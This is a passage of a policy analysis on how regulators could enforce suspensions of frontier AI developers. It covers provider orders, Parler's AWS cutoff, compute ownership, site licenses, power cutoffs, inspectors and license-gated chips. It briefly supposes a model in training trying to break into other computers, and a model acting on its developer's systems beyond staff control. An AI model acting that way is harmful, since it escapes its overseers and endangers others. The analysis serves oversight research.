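Ending the suspension took much longer. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable came back on July 1, after a little over 18 days. Classmethod got an answer from it on Amazon Bedrock at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time that day, though two other ways of calling the model there failed for reasons the tester could not establish.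 GitHub re-enabled it in Copilot the same day. The cloud services returned about a day after Anthropic got permission, and most of the delay came from negotiating that permission and fixing the safeguards.

### Amazon's suspension of Parler

No provider has cut off a frontier developer on a regulator's orders. AWS's suspension of Parler in January 2021, which Parler opposed, is better documented than most cut-offs by providers. AWS had spent several weeks alerting Parler to posts that encouraged violence. On January 8, Twitter banned President Trump, and many Twitter users moved to Parler. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a backlog of about 26,000 posts that Parler acknowledged might encourage violence.

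AWS gave notice on January 9 and suspended the account at the end of January 10, so Parler had a little more than a day to prepare. AWS also promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it to other servers. In a license suspension, doing the same would help the developer restart the forbidden work elsewhere.

Parler sued the next day, arguing that its contract required 30 days' notice before termination. The court's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* shows that the judge had Parler notify AWS, asked both sides for further arguments and held a hearing. On January 21, she ruled that Parler was unlikely to prove a breach of contract and that it was "not a close call", according to *Parler loses bid to require Amazon to restore service* (2021), a news report reposted by The Westerner.

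Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle* that on the day of the ruling Parler had only a bare-bones web page, run through a Russian-owned service. The social network itself returned after five weeks, on February 15, with a small Los Angeles hosting company, SkySilk. If AWS had been enforcing a 45-day suspension, Parler would have escaped the last ten days by changing suppliers.

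The Parler case shows that a provider can cut off an unwilling customer in about a day, and that the customer may not get a court to reverse this in time. But AWS made the decision itself, about a customer whose posts had become an embarrassment, so the case does not show how a provider would react to an order it disliked. AWS also hosted Parler directly, so it did not have to search for accounts belonging to resellers and subsidiaries.

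### An illustrative example with three providers

In this example, a regulator suspends all activities of Marram, an AI developer. It can send the order to Marram or to three providers: the operator of the training cluster, the reseller behind the chatbot, and the cloud company that sells Marram's model through a hosted service. The regulator already knows about the operator and the hosted service, but it learns of the reseller only the next day, from Marram's invoices. Times are counted from when the regulator signs the order. They are all invented, though the three hours Marram takes to carry out the order are roughly in line with what Anthropic needed in June.

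| Hours | Marram | Cluster operator | Reseller | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Identification of accounts | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Execution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Activity has stopped after** | **4** | **7.5** | **23** | **2** |
| Confirmation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Regulator has confirmed it after** | **6** | **9.5** | **26** | **3** |

If the developer, Marram, cooperates, it stops everything in 4 hours. The order to providers takes 23 hours because of the reseller, although the hosted service stops in 2 hours.

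A licensing law could remove most of that difference before an emergency by requiring every developer to list its compute suppliers in its license application and keep the list current. Delivery to the reseller would then take half an hour instead of 20 hours, the chatbot would stop after 3.5 hours, and the cluster operator would become the slowest provider at 7.5 hours. A dishonest developer could omit a supplier, but that would be a violation for which it might lose its license.

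The cluster operator can also stop the main training run faster by changing the order of its work. It spends six hours looking for accounts in the names of subsidiaries and contractors, but it knows from the start which account holds the 40,000 chips. If it closes that account before it searches for the others, the run stops after an hour and a half, sooner than a cooperative Marram would have stopped it. For a dangerous training run at a known site, an order to the supplier may therefore work faster than an order to the developer.

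Suppose each company has a 95 percent chance of obeying on time, independently of the others. An order to Marram then succeeds completely 95 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for an order to all three providers (0.95³). But if Marram refuses, everything keeps running, whereas if only the reseller refuses, the training run and the hosted service still stop. Assuming independence understates the chance that several providers refuse together, because if one company's lawyers think an order is void, the others' lawyers probably will too.

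### Cooperative, slow and defiant developers

The regulator gains little by ordering providers to act when the developer cooperates. The developer can find all its own jobs, stop one model without affecting the others, and instruct its resellers and hosted services. In June, the only things missing were a way to check nationality and a clear explanation of what Anthropic had to fix.

A developer can stall without refusing by asking what "internal use" covers, requesting more time, or saying it has nearly finished. Anthropic did a mild version of this before the letter arrived. It kept the models online while it argued, as it was entitled to do without a legal order, and about nine hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the shutdown. That delay would hardly matter for training, since Marram's cluster performs only about half a percent of the FRONTIER Act's threshold in nine hours. It could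 matter a great deal if criminals were using a model to break into hospitals. When a developer is slow, the possibility of an order to its provider is useful mainly because it makes the deadline believable.

A developer may defy an order if it decides that disobeying is worth the penalty. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the maximum fine for one violation lasting 45 days is $450 million. That is less than 0.05 percent of Anthropic's June valuation, which Herrera and Nolan put at $965 billion. A company of that size could budget for the fine, but its executives would find the bill's criminal penalties harder to accept. No frontier developer is known to have defied a formal US order, which may be because such orders are so new.

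Part of Premise 4 is that suppliers obey more readily than developers. The best evidence comes from an episode in which Anthropic was the supplier. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, several weeks before the June directive, the government asked the company to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and that it did so quickly. But Anthropic would not withdraw Fable on request. It apparently found it far easier to give up one customer than its newest product, and the premise relies on that difference in motive.

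Anthropic obeyed the June letter the same evening, although Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". In February, Anthropic's cloud suppliers had kept serving it despite the defense secretary's ban on contractors doing business with the company. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the June letter was a formal directive to a named company, with penalties attached, while the February ban was a social media post.

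Amazon reported the flaw even though it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a provider loses much less by reporting a flaw than by disconnecting a huge customer.

Premise 4 is plausible for informal requests and for suspensions broad enough to threaten a developer's survival. But nothing yet suggests that a supplier would act on a clear legal order with serious penalties sooner than the developer would.

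### Customers who lose unrelated services

The June directive covered two models, so Anthropic's customers could keep using the others. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft made Claude generally available in Foundry, its hosted model service, on June 29, while Fable was still suspended. If the government had instead told Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop supplying Anthropic altogether, companies that used older Claude models for customer service or accounting would have lost them too, although no one had found anything wrong with those models.

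Even a narrow suspension can probably do more harm than the June suspension did, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and few businesses can have come to depend on it. If a regulator suspended a model that had been on sale for a year, hospitals, banks and software companies would need to test a replacement before switching, and some would learn of the suspension from error messages, as Netlify's customers may have.

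Some of the people a suspension affects do work that reduces danger. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, examined Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that Fable's value to people defending computer systems outweighed the risk that attackers would use the technique (Kahn 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, a regulator deciding whether to suspend a security tool has to consider the flaws that defenders will not find while it is unavailable.

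A provider-side order also makes a mistake harder to correct. A developer that obeyed an overbroad order can restore service itself as soon as the regulator corrects it. With a provider-side order, the regulator has to tell providers separately, and they may wait for reassurance before restoring service, as Apple and Google did for almost four weeks before returning TikTok to their app stores.

### Safety work and evidence

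Anthropic got its models back partly by training a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also raises more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic also ran the same vulnerability tests on several other models, and researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. All of this work took compute, and some of it required running the suspended model.

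If Marram rents all its chips and every provider closes its account, it cannot do this work. The regulator may have told Marram to fix a fault before it regains its license, while also taking away the machines it needs to do so. A suspension of internal use would have the same effect even if Marram kept its chips, unless the order permitted repairs and testing.

The regulator could instead leave Marram with, say, 500 of its 40,000 chips. Those could perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in 18 days, or 0.3 percent of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. That would probably be plenty for a classifier but far too little for a new frontier model. It might be enough to make an existing model more capable, though, so the regulator would want its own staff to see what Marram ran.

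A sudden shutdown can also destroy evidence. When a machine loses power, it loses the contents of its working memory, including any activity logs not yet saved. If the regulator suspended Marram because a model in training had tried to break into other computers, investigators would want to know what the model was doing in its last few minutes. The operator could copy the machines' memory before turning them off, but the model would keep running in the meantime.

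Routine deletion is slower and easier to overlook. To detect misuse, Anthropic keeps what Fable's users send and receive for up to 30 days, then deletes it. If a company with the same policy were suspended for 45 days, it could delete records from the days before the order while the suspension was still in force. An order should therefore require its recipient to stop scheduled deletions as well as the suspended activity.

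Providers are better placed than developers to preserve evidence. A developer that receives an order keeps control of the records that might prove it broke the rules, and a dishonest one could erase them before investigators arrived. A provider can freeze the developer's storage within minutes and usually has less reason to destroy anything. However, it may hold only encrypted files, so investigators could still need the developer's keys.

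### Staged cut-offs and exemptions

Stopping Marram's activities at different times could reduce these harms. Customers do not use a model that is still in training, so the cluster operator can stop the training run at once. The chatbot could stay up for another day with a notice telling customers to move their work elsewhere, and services that protect life might get longer. Parler's users also got about a day's notice.

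Staging a suspension is a poor idea if the product itself is the danger. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse of Fable while Anthropic dealt with the flaw, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. If they were right about the danger, giving customers a day's notice would also have alerted attackers. The regulator should therefore set the stages according to the fault it has found rather than give every customer a standard grace period.

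Exemptions let particular customers keep their access. The June 26 approval worked like one, letting selected US organizations regain Mythos four days before the controls ended. Anthropic could carry this out because it knew who its Mythos customers were. The operator of a hosted service also knows its customers and could exempt some of them. But the company that rents Marram the machines for its chatbot sees only Marram's account or the reseller's, so it could not keep a hospital online while cutting off everyone else. Exemptions on rented machines therefore depend on the developer's help, and a defiant developer could abuse them by running forbidden work under cover of the exempt service.

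### An order to the developer with providers in reserve

The regulator can use both routes. It could order Marram to stop within a set time and, on the same day, order the providers to disconnect Marram only if it misses the deadline. In the meantime, the providers would find Marram's accounts, freeze its stored files and refuse its requests for extra capacity.

The advantage lies in the overlap. If Marram misses the deadline, each provider's part of the work stops after:

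the later of (the deadline) and (delivery + identification) + execution

With a six-hour deadline and the times in the example, the cluster operator is ready at 6.5 hours and stops the training run at 7.5, the same time as if the regulator had gone to the providers first. The hosted service stops at 7 hours. The reseller still takes 23 hours if the regulator has to find it, or 7 if Marram's license application listed it. If the regulator waited until Marram missed the deadline before contacting any provider, the operator would finish at 13.5 hours and a reseller the regulator had to find would finish at 29.

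If Marram cooperates, everything stops after 4 hours and customers lose only what the order covers. Sending the order to the developer first therefore adds little delay, provided the suppliers prepare while they wait.

An order with a six-hour deadline does give Marram a warning. In that time its cluster can perform another 0.35 percent of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which is tolerable for most faults. Marram could also copy its weights, so the providers have to freeze the files before or when Marram receives its order. Freezing files can break a running service that needs to write to them, so the providers might have to block only large downloads and deletions until the deadline.

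A more troubling objection is that a company might obey an unlawful order instead of contesting it if it knows its whole cluster could be shut off by the evening. After the June directive, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". A standing backup order would add to that pressure. The law could let the developer ask a judge to put the backup on hold while the original order stayed in force, and require the judge to rule before the deadline. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours when they have to. A full hearing takes longer, as Parler's ten days and Anthropic's 17 days suggest, so the first decision would rest on very little evidence.

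In a few situations the regulator should order the providers to act immediately, and should tell the developer at the same time. One is when the developer has defied an earlier order or started destroying records. Another is when the developer might want to obey but can't, because intruders have taken over its systems or its own model is acting on them in ways its staff cannot stop.

A provider is also useful when the developer obeys, because the regulator can check the developer's claims against the provider's usage records. If Marram trained on chips in its own building, the regulator would have no comparable records to confirm that it had stopped, and no provider to carry out the backup order.

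## Developers that own their own clusters

If Marram owned its 40,000 chips and the building that houses them, the regulator would have no supplier it could order to cut off Marram's compute. Premise 2 is that other companies supply most of a frontier developer's compute. At the end of 2025 this was true of OpenAI and Anthropic but not of Google, Meta or SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI.

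### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip on 8-bit numbers, so a chip that is 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5. The table's estimates of compute use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of its supplier information comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

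The Alibaba row covers only one data center, in Hebei province. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 213,211 of Nvidia's H20 chips there. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia made for China. Based on its published speed, the 213,211 chips equal about 32,000 H100s.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Share from other companies | Main chip owners | Buildings and operation |
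|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (December 2025) | Virtually all (September 2026) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave (2026) | Cloud companies and their landlords |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (December 2025) | Virtually all (September 2026) | Amazon, Google, SpaceX, leasing companies (2026) | Suppliers and landlords |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (December 2025) | Little known rental in December 2025; Google rents about 280,000 from SpaceX (from October 2026) | Google | Mostly Google |
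| Meta | 996,000 (December 2025) | About 9 percent (December 2025) | Meta | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 (December 2025) | About 10 percent or less (December 2025) | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Alibaba | 32,000 at one site (January 2026) | Unknown | Alibaba | Apparently Alibaba |

The five American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and other companies supplied roughly half. Premise 2 is therefore borderline for the industry as a whole, but none of the five matches that average. A regulator could reach nearly all of OpenAI's compute through suppliers, but hardly any of SpaceX's.

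These estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's total could be anywhere from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. The figures also go out of date quickly. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt of computing capacity on March 31, 2026, and 1.7 gigawatts on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

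Ownership of AI compute is concentrated, which helps a regulator because it has fewer companies to send orders to. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But Google, the largest owner, is also a frontier developer. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it held around a quarter of all the compute that chip makers had sold since 2022. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and an American order would have little force against sites like Alibaba's.

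### Chips, buildings and operators

A developer may control one layer of its supply and rent another. At Lake Mariner, a former coal plant in New York State, TeraWulf provides the site and Fluidstack, a data center operator, leases the buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) lists a third company, AI XPV Platform, as the owner of the chips, which Google designed, and Anthropic as their likely user. By October 31, 2026, the site had computing power equivalent to about 293,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026).

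A regulator that wanted to stop work at Lake Mariner would do best to write to whoever runs the machines, presumably Fluidstack. The owner of the chips may have no staff on site, and the landlord's main way to stop work is to cut the power.

Meta may own and use the chips planned for a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, run by QTS, a landlord. Epoch AI listed Meta as both owner and user on October 30 but marked both entries as speculative. If they are right, Meta would have a landlord but no cloud operator. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, by contrast, SpaceX owns and runs the chips and Anthropic uses them.

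Anthropic is moving away from ordinary cloud rental. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic Direct, an initiative in which Anthropic leases chips and its partners find the land and power and manage the buildings. Rent under the main lease is $125.2 billion over five years. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first of these facilities opened in 2026. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of that year, while its signed leases for future capacity grew to about $321.4 billion. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced that its funds and GIC, a Singaporean state investor, would own a company that builds data centers and leases them to Anthropic.

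Anthropic would still depend on other companies, but more of them would be landlords and leasing companies. A cloud operator can close an account in minutes, whereas a leasing company may be able to do little more than end the lease, which could take a lawsuit. If Anthropic's own staff took over the software that runs these clusters, premise 2 would still technically hold, but the suppliers would no longer have the control that makes premise 3 plausible.

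Payment terms could also give cloud companies a good reason to prefer suspension orders directed at the developer rather than at them. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. Under terms like these, a supplier could keep its income if a regulator told Anthropic to stop using the machines, but lose it if the regulator told the supplier to stop providing them.

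### How much of a developer's compute an order can reach

Coverage is the share of a developer's usable compute that a regulator can stop through independent suppliers:

Coverage = compute held by independent suppliers who can be ordered to stop ÷ all the compute the developer can use

A supplier is independent if the developer does not control it and no parent company controls both. Amazon and Google are independent suppliers of Anthropic even though they own shares in it. "Usable" excludes machines that the developer cannot reassign, such as those a cloud company uses to run a hosted model service. Epoch AI estimates that these made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total in 2025. The examples below include them because the division is uncertain.

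Anthropic rents most of its compute, so if a regulator could reach every supplier, it would cover close to 100 percent of that compute. A single letter to Amazon would cover much of it. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 39 percent of Anthropic's compute, and Anthropic was probably its only or main user.

If the regulator instead missed suppliers that hold a tenth of the total, Anthropic would keep 119,000 H100-equivalents. The next table shows what it could do with that amount or less. The training figures assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and that all the remaining chips can work on one run. The figures for running a model assume a trillion weights of two bytes each. These weights would fill the memory of 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, so 32 chips could hold one copy and leave memory for the computation.

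| Coverage | Compute left (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | Copies of the model it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,190,000 | 2.4 days | 37,000 |
| 90% | 119,000 | 24 days | 3,700 |
| 99% | 11,900 | 8 months | 370 |
| 99.9% | 1,190 | 6.7 years | 37 |

With 90 percent coverage, Anthropic could still run thousands of copies of a large model, each answering many users at once. It could also train a new model past the July FRONTIER Act's threshold before a 45-day order expired. To prevent that training run, the regulator would have to leave Anthropic with fewer than about 64,000 H100-equivalents, which requires coverage of nearly 95 percent. If Anthropic's fleet doubled, the regulator would need more than 97 percent. Preventing Anthropic from running even one copy would take 99.997 percent.

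The assumption that the chips can work together is more realistic if the regulator misses one large site than if the chips are scattered among small suppliers. Lake Mariner alone had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, which is about two and a half times 119,000.

Meta owns most of the computing power its AI lab uses. At the end of 2025, the lab used about 892,000 H100-equivalents of Meta's own chips and rented about 91,000, so coverage was around 9 percent. The rented amount could have been anywhere from zero to 279,000. If every supplier had cut Meta off, the lab could still have performed 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days under the same assumptions.

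Meta could also have replaced the compute it lost. It had about 1.72 million H100-equivalents running in its own data centers and used nearly half of them for other work, mainly running the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Moving 11 percent of those chips to the AI lab would have made up for the suppliers' withdrawal. Meta would have lost some advertising revenue, a much milder penalty than losing its compute.

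Meta's coverage has probably risen since. Epoch AI counts reported deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius that would together cost Meta $7 billion to $8 billion a year once fully active. At the 2025 rental price Epoch AI assumes, $7.5 billion would pay for about 640,000 H100-equivalents. That would raise coverage to about 42 percent of the chips Meta's lab was using at the end of 2025. The true figure is probably lower because Meta has also been buying chips, and a cut-off would still leave the lab with all the chips Meta owns.

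### When the supplier is the developer

Suppose a regulator suspends Google's license for a Gemini model and orders Google, as a compute provider, to stop supplying Google DeepMind. Google's cloud staff run the machines that DeepMind's researchers use, but both groups work for the same chief executive. The same lawyers would read the order, and the same shareholders would bear the cost of obeying it.

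Premise 4 relies on the supplier having less to lose than the developer. Google is both for Gemini, so it would lose the same things in either role. If it had already decided to defy an order to stop using the model, it would have no new reason to obey an order to stop supplying itself with compute. A provider-side order to Google about Gemini is therefore equivalent to a developer-side order.

Google could put its data centers into a subsidiary with its own name and managers, but the parent company would still control both the subsidiary and the developer. A licensing law should therefore require regulators to check who controls a supplier, much as sanctions law can cover a company because of who owns it. Control may be unclear when a supplier holds a large minority stake in the developer, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. But Microsoft has its own shareholders and criminal liability, so it could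 plausibly obey an order that OpenAI resisted.

Whether a compute provider is independent of the suspended developer depends on whose license is suspended. An order to Google to switch off the chips Anthropic rents from it would go to an independent provider if the regulator had suspended Anthropic's license, but if the regulator had suspended Google's own license, Google would be both the provider and the suspended developer.

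### Developers that rent clusters to their rivals

SpaceX trains the Grok models and rents some of its clusters to competitors. In May 2026 it agreed to supply Anthropic with all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. It was due to begin renting 110,000 chips to Google in October for $920 million a month. It also has a smaller deal with Reflection AI, another developer. Epoch AI estimates that in mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents and kept about 1.1 million of them.

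If a regulator suspended Anthropic's license, SpaceX would be an independent supplier with mixed motives. SpaceX's filing put Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison 2026). Later agreements raise this to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of Anthropic's October filing (*Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). At that rate, a 45-day suspension would put about $4.7 billion of SpaceX's revenue at risk. For comparison, SpaceX's whole AI segment earned $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

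On the other hand, SpaceX would be free to use the idle chips to train Grok while a rival was suspended. A regulator would worry less that SpaceX would defy an order than that it would enforce one too aggressively, so the draft clause's limits on what a provider may do with an order would be especially useful.

SpaceX can withdraw the chips without an order. The May agreements let either side leave on 90 days' notice. Under the terms in Anthropic's October filing, neither can give notice before January 2027, so the earliest either could leave is April 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. A developer that rents from a rival can therefore lose its compute for purely commercial reasons, although the 90 days' notice gives it time to look for more.

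If the regulator suspended SpaceX's license instead, the order would apply to SpaceX as a developer, though the chips would be in the same buildings. SpaceX would have to stop Grok without disrupting its tenants. In May it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, where Anthropic also rents capacity, so shutting off the whole site would also interrupt Anthropic's lawful work.

Google's rental from SpaceX gives a regulator only a little leverage over Google. If DeepMind received all 280,000 rented H100-equivalents and its other compute had not grown since December 2025, coverage would be about 15 percent. Google has almost certainly added chips of its own since then, and it may use the rented ones outside DeepMind.

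### Ways to reach a developer that owns its cluster

| Measure | Who would have to act | How selective it is | Whether it exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating internal supply as provision | The developer's own data center staff | Potentially one model or activity | Proposed in 2024 |
| Licensing large data centers | The site's operator | The whole site, unless the license has finer conditions | Proposed; no such US license for AI |
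| Orders to landlords | The building's owner | The whole building | No AI power; similar duties in drug law |
| Orders to power suppliers | The utility or gas supplier | The whole site | Only for other purposes, such as grid emergencies |
| Ending chip makers' support | Nvidia, AMD and other makers | One customer, but with a slow effect | For export violations |
| Inspectors on site | The developer, watched by officials | One job, if inspectors can see the software | In other industries |
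| Chips that need a renewable license | The chip maker and the regulator | One chip | Research designs |

### Treating internal supply as provision

Heim and colleagues anticipated that a developer might avoid the rules for providers by calling its use of compute internal. They define a compute provider broadly enough to include companies such as Meta that use most of their compute themselves. Under their proposal, Meta's data center division would have to keep records on its AI lab, much as a cloud company keeps records on a customer.

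This definition closes a loophole. Records from an internal division could show how many chips the lab used and when, and a company that falsified them would commit a separate offense. A law that burdened only rented compute would also reward developers for buying their own, and the definition would remove that incentive. But it would not make the internal division an independent supplier, and Meta's management could still overrule its data center staff.

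Congress could give those staff a stronger reason to refuse an unlawful instruction by requiring the managers of very large AI clusters to hold individual licenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licenses the operators who run a reactor's controls as well as the company that owns it, and an operator who breaks the rules can lose that license. Cluster managers who ignored an order to stop a training run could lose theirs too, so their careers would not depend entirely on the developer. No government has done this for AI, and a determined company might find managers willing to risk their licenses.

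### Licensing large data centers

Microsoft's 2023 plan would have licensed data centers as well as developers. Such a license would apply to any data center operator, whether it served customers or only itself, so Google and Meta could not avoid licensing by using their own machines. The number of sites is manageable. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, though it does not claim to have found them all.

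A site license would give the regulator a stronger threat. If Meta ignored the suspension of one model, the regulator could suspend the license for the building, making everything Meta ran there unlawful, including its advertising systems. Meta would have reason to take that threat seriously, but carrying it out would penalize systems that had nothing to do with the violation. At Colossus 2, it would also punish SpaceX's tenants. The regulator would still be relying on an order to the company that had just disobeyed one.

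The conditions attached to a site license may be more useful than the power to suspend it. The regulator could require a power meter outside the operator's control, a tested way to stop individual jobs, and access for inspectors before a cluster opens. A developer seeking permission to open a multibillion-dollar building has a strong incentive to accept these terms, but one already in a dispute over a suspended model does not.

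A size threshold in megawatts would be simple, and Epoch AI uses roughly 100 megawatts at full size to decide which sites to track. But a fixed megawatt threshold would allow more computing capacity as chips become more efficient. Lake Mariner's 210 megawatts supported about 293,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, so a site with the same equipment that stayed just under 100 megawatts would have almost 140,000 and could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. A threshold based on computing capacity would avoid this problem but would be harder to inspect from outside.

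### Landlords and power suppliers

A developer that owns its chips may still rent the building that houses them. The landlord can usually lock the doors or cut the electricity, but either would stop everything inside, including lawful services. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack leases the site from TeraWulf, so TeraWulf could carry out an order to stop Anthropic's work there only by cutting off Fluidstack.

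A licensing law could forbid landlords to house a suspended cluster after being notified of the suspension. A 1986 federal law set a precedent by making it a crime to knowingly rent out a place for making or using illegal drugs. Without a rule like this for clusters, a landlord that locked out a paying tenant would probably be breaking the lease. The rule would not help where the developer owns the building, as SpaceX does in Memphis, because there is no landlord.

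Nearly every data center needs outside energy. In November 2026, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) ranked New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts for computing, and Colossus 2 second, at about 946. Epoch AI expects four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. No developer could hide or quickly move a load that size.

Some rules already let authorities disconnect data centers. A Texas law of June 2025 requires new customers that draw at least 75 megawatts to be able to cut their demand during a grid emergency. The same equipment could be used to enforce an AI order, but the legal authority would not extend to that use because it applies only to electricity shortages. Otherwise, a utility generally has to serve customers who pay.

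On-site power makes cutting off electricity a less dependable way to enforce a suspension. Some of the facilities planned for Anthropic will have their own natural gas plants, and Global Data Center Hub reports power and data center contracts that last 20 years. An order to the local utility would not shut off the power plant at such a site, so the regulator would have to order the plant's operator or the gas supplier to stop. Many data centers also have backup generators and fuel, which could keep a training run going long enough to save its progress or perhaps finish.

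Governments could also try to enforce a suspension by revoking permits for on-site power plants, though the legal basis would be weak. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI ran gas turbines at Colossus 1 for months without an air pollution permit, arguing that they were temporary. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. The department could revoke the permit over pollution, but a court would probably reject a revocation whose real purpose was to stop an unsafe model.

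Cutting power can also destroy evidence, and a sudden drop in demand of several hundred megawatts can disturb the grid. A regulator would have reason to cut power only when the danger was grave and the developer had refused every other option.

### Ending chip makers' support

Nvidia supplies its customers with software updates, technical help and replacement parts. Export law already bars companies from servicing controlled items for a firm under a denial order, and Congress could extend that ban to domestic license suspensions. A handful of chip makers would have to comply, and only the suspended developer would be affected.

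However, a chip can keep running without its maker's permission until it fails. In its 2024 account of training Llama 3, Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faulty chip memory over 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips. At that rate, a cluster of 40,000 chips would have about 450 such faults during a 45-day suspension. Even if every fault permanently disabled a different chip, Marram would lose only about 1 percent of its compute.

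Withdrawing support would matter more over several years, when Marram would want new software and a new generation of chips. It would have little effect on Google, because around three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself. A regulator that ordered the maker of those chips to withdraw support would again be ordering the developer itself. It could order the companies that supply Google's new chips, such as Broadcom and contract manufacturers, to stop deliveries, but the chips already in Google's data centers would keep working.

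### Inspectors on site

Government inspectors could check whether a developer had obeyed a suspension, which matters most where no supplier has independent records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants. Amodei's November proposal would similarly place outside evaluators in AI laboratories, though mainly to assess models.

An inspector who could see the software that assigns jobs to chips could confirm that a training run had stopped while the chatbot continued. No landlord or utility can be that selective. The inspector would need technical training, and the developer would want strict secrecy rules, because the inspector might also see its plans for the next model. Checking power use as well would make it harder for the developer to show the inspector a false list of jobs.

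Monitoring a cluster does not by itself let a regulator shut it down, but a law could link the two, as it does in the meat industry. American slaughterhouses may operate only under federal inspection, and the Department of Agriculture can suspend a plant by withdrawing its inspectors, after which the plant cannot lawfully sell its meat. Congress could likewise make it illegal to run a very large cluster without an inspector's approval. A defiant developer could still leave the machines on, but the regulator would know within hours and could ask a court to send federal marshals to the cluster, which would be easy to find.

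### Chips that need a renewable license

A chip could be designed to run only with a current license from a regulator. James Petrie published a design for this in 2024, called offline licensing. Each license is a short digital message, signed with the regulator's secret key, that allows a specific chip a certain amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts its operations and stops when it has used up the allowance. It needs no internet connection. The regulator enforces a suspension by issuing no more licenses for the developer's chips.

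This would work in a building the developer owned. It would also let a regulator ration compute, for example by renewing 500 of Marram's 40,000 chips so that its engineers could fix a fault. The chip could not detect which model it was running, so suspending one model would still require another method.

How quickly a suspension stops the chips depends on the size of their allowance. If Marram's chips had just received a 30-day allowance, the cluster could perform another 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations after a suspension, or 42 percent of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A one-day allowance would cut this to 1.4 percent. But with such short licenses, a failure in the regulator's system could stop hospitals' and banks' AI services within a day. An attacker who blocked renewals could do the same, and a hostile government could use the same power against any developer it disliked.

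Petrie estimated that existing chips could support a basic version within about a year through a change to their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had the necessary security features. He acknowledged that somebody with physical access could attack the hardware, though perhaps not reliably across thousands of chips. Developers that own their clusters have this access, and later evidence made it look more worrying. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from the protected areas of modern server processors.

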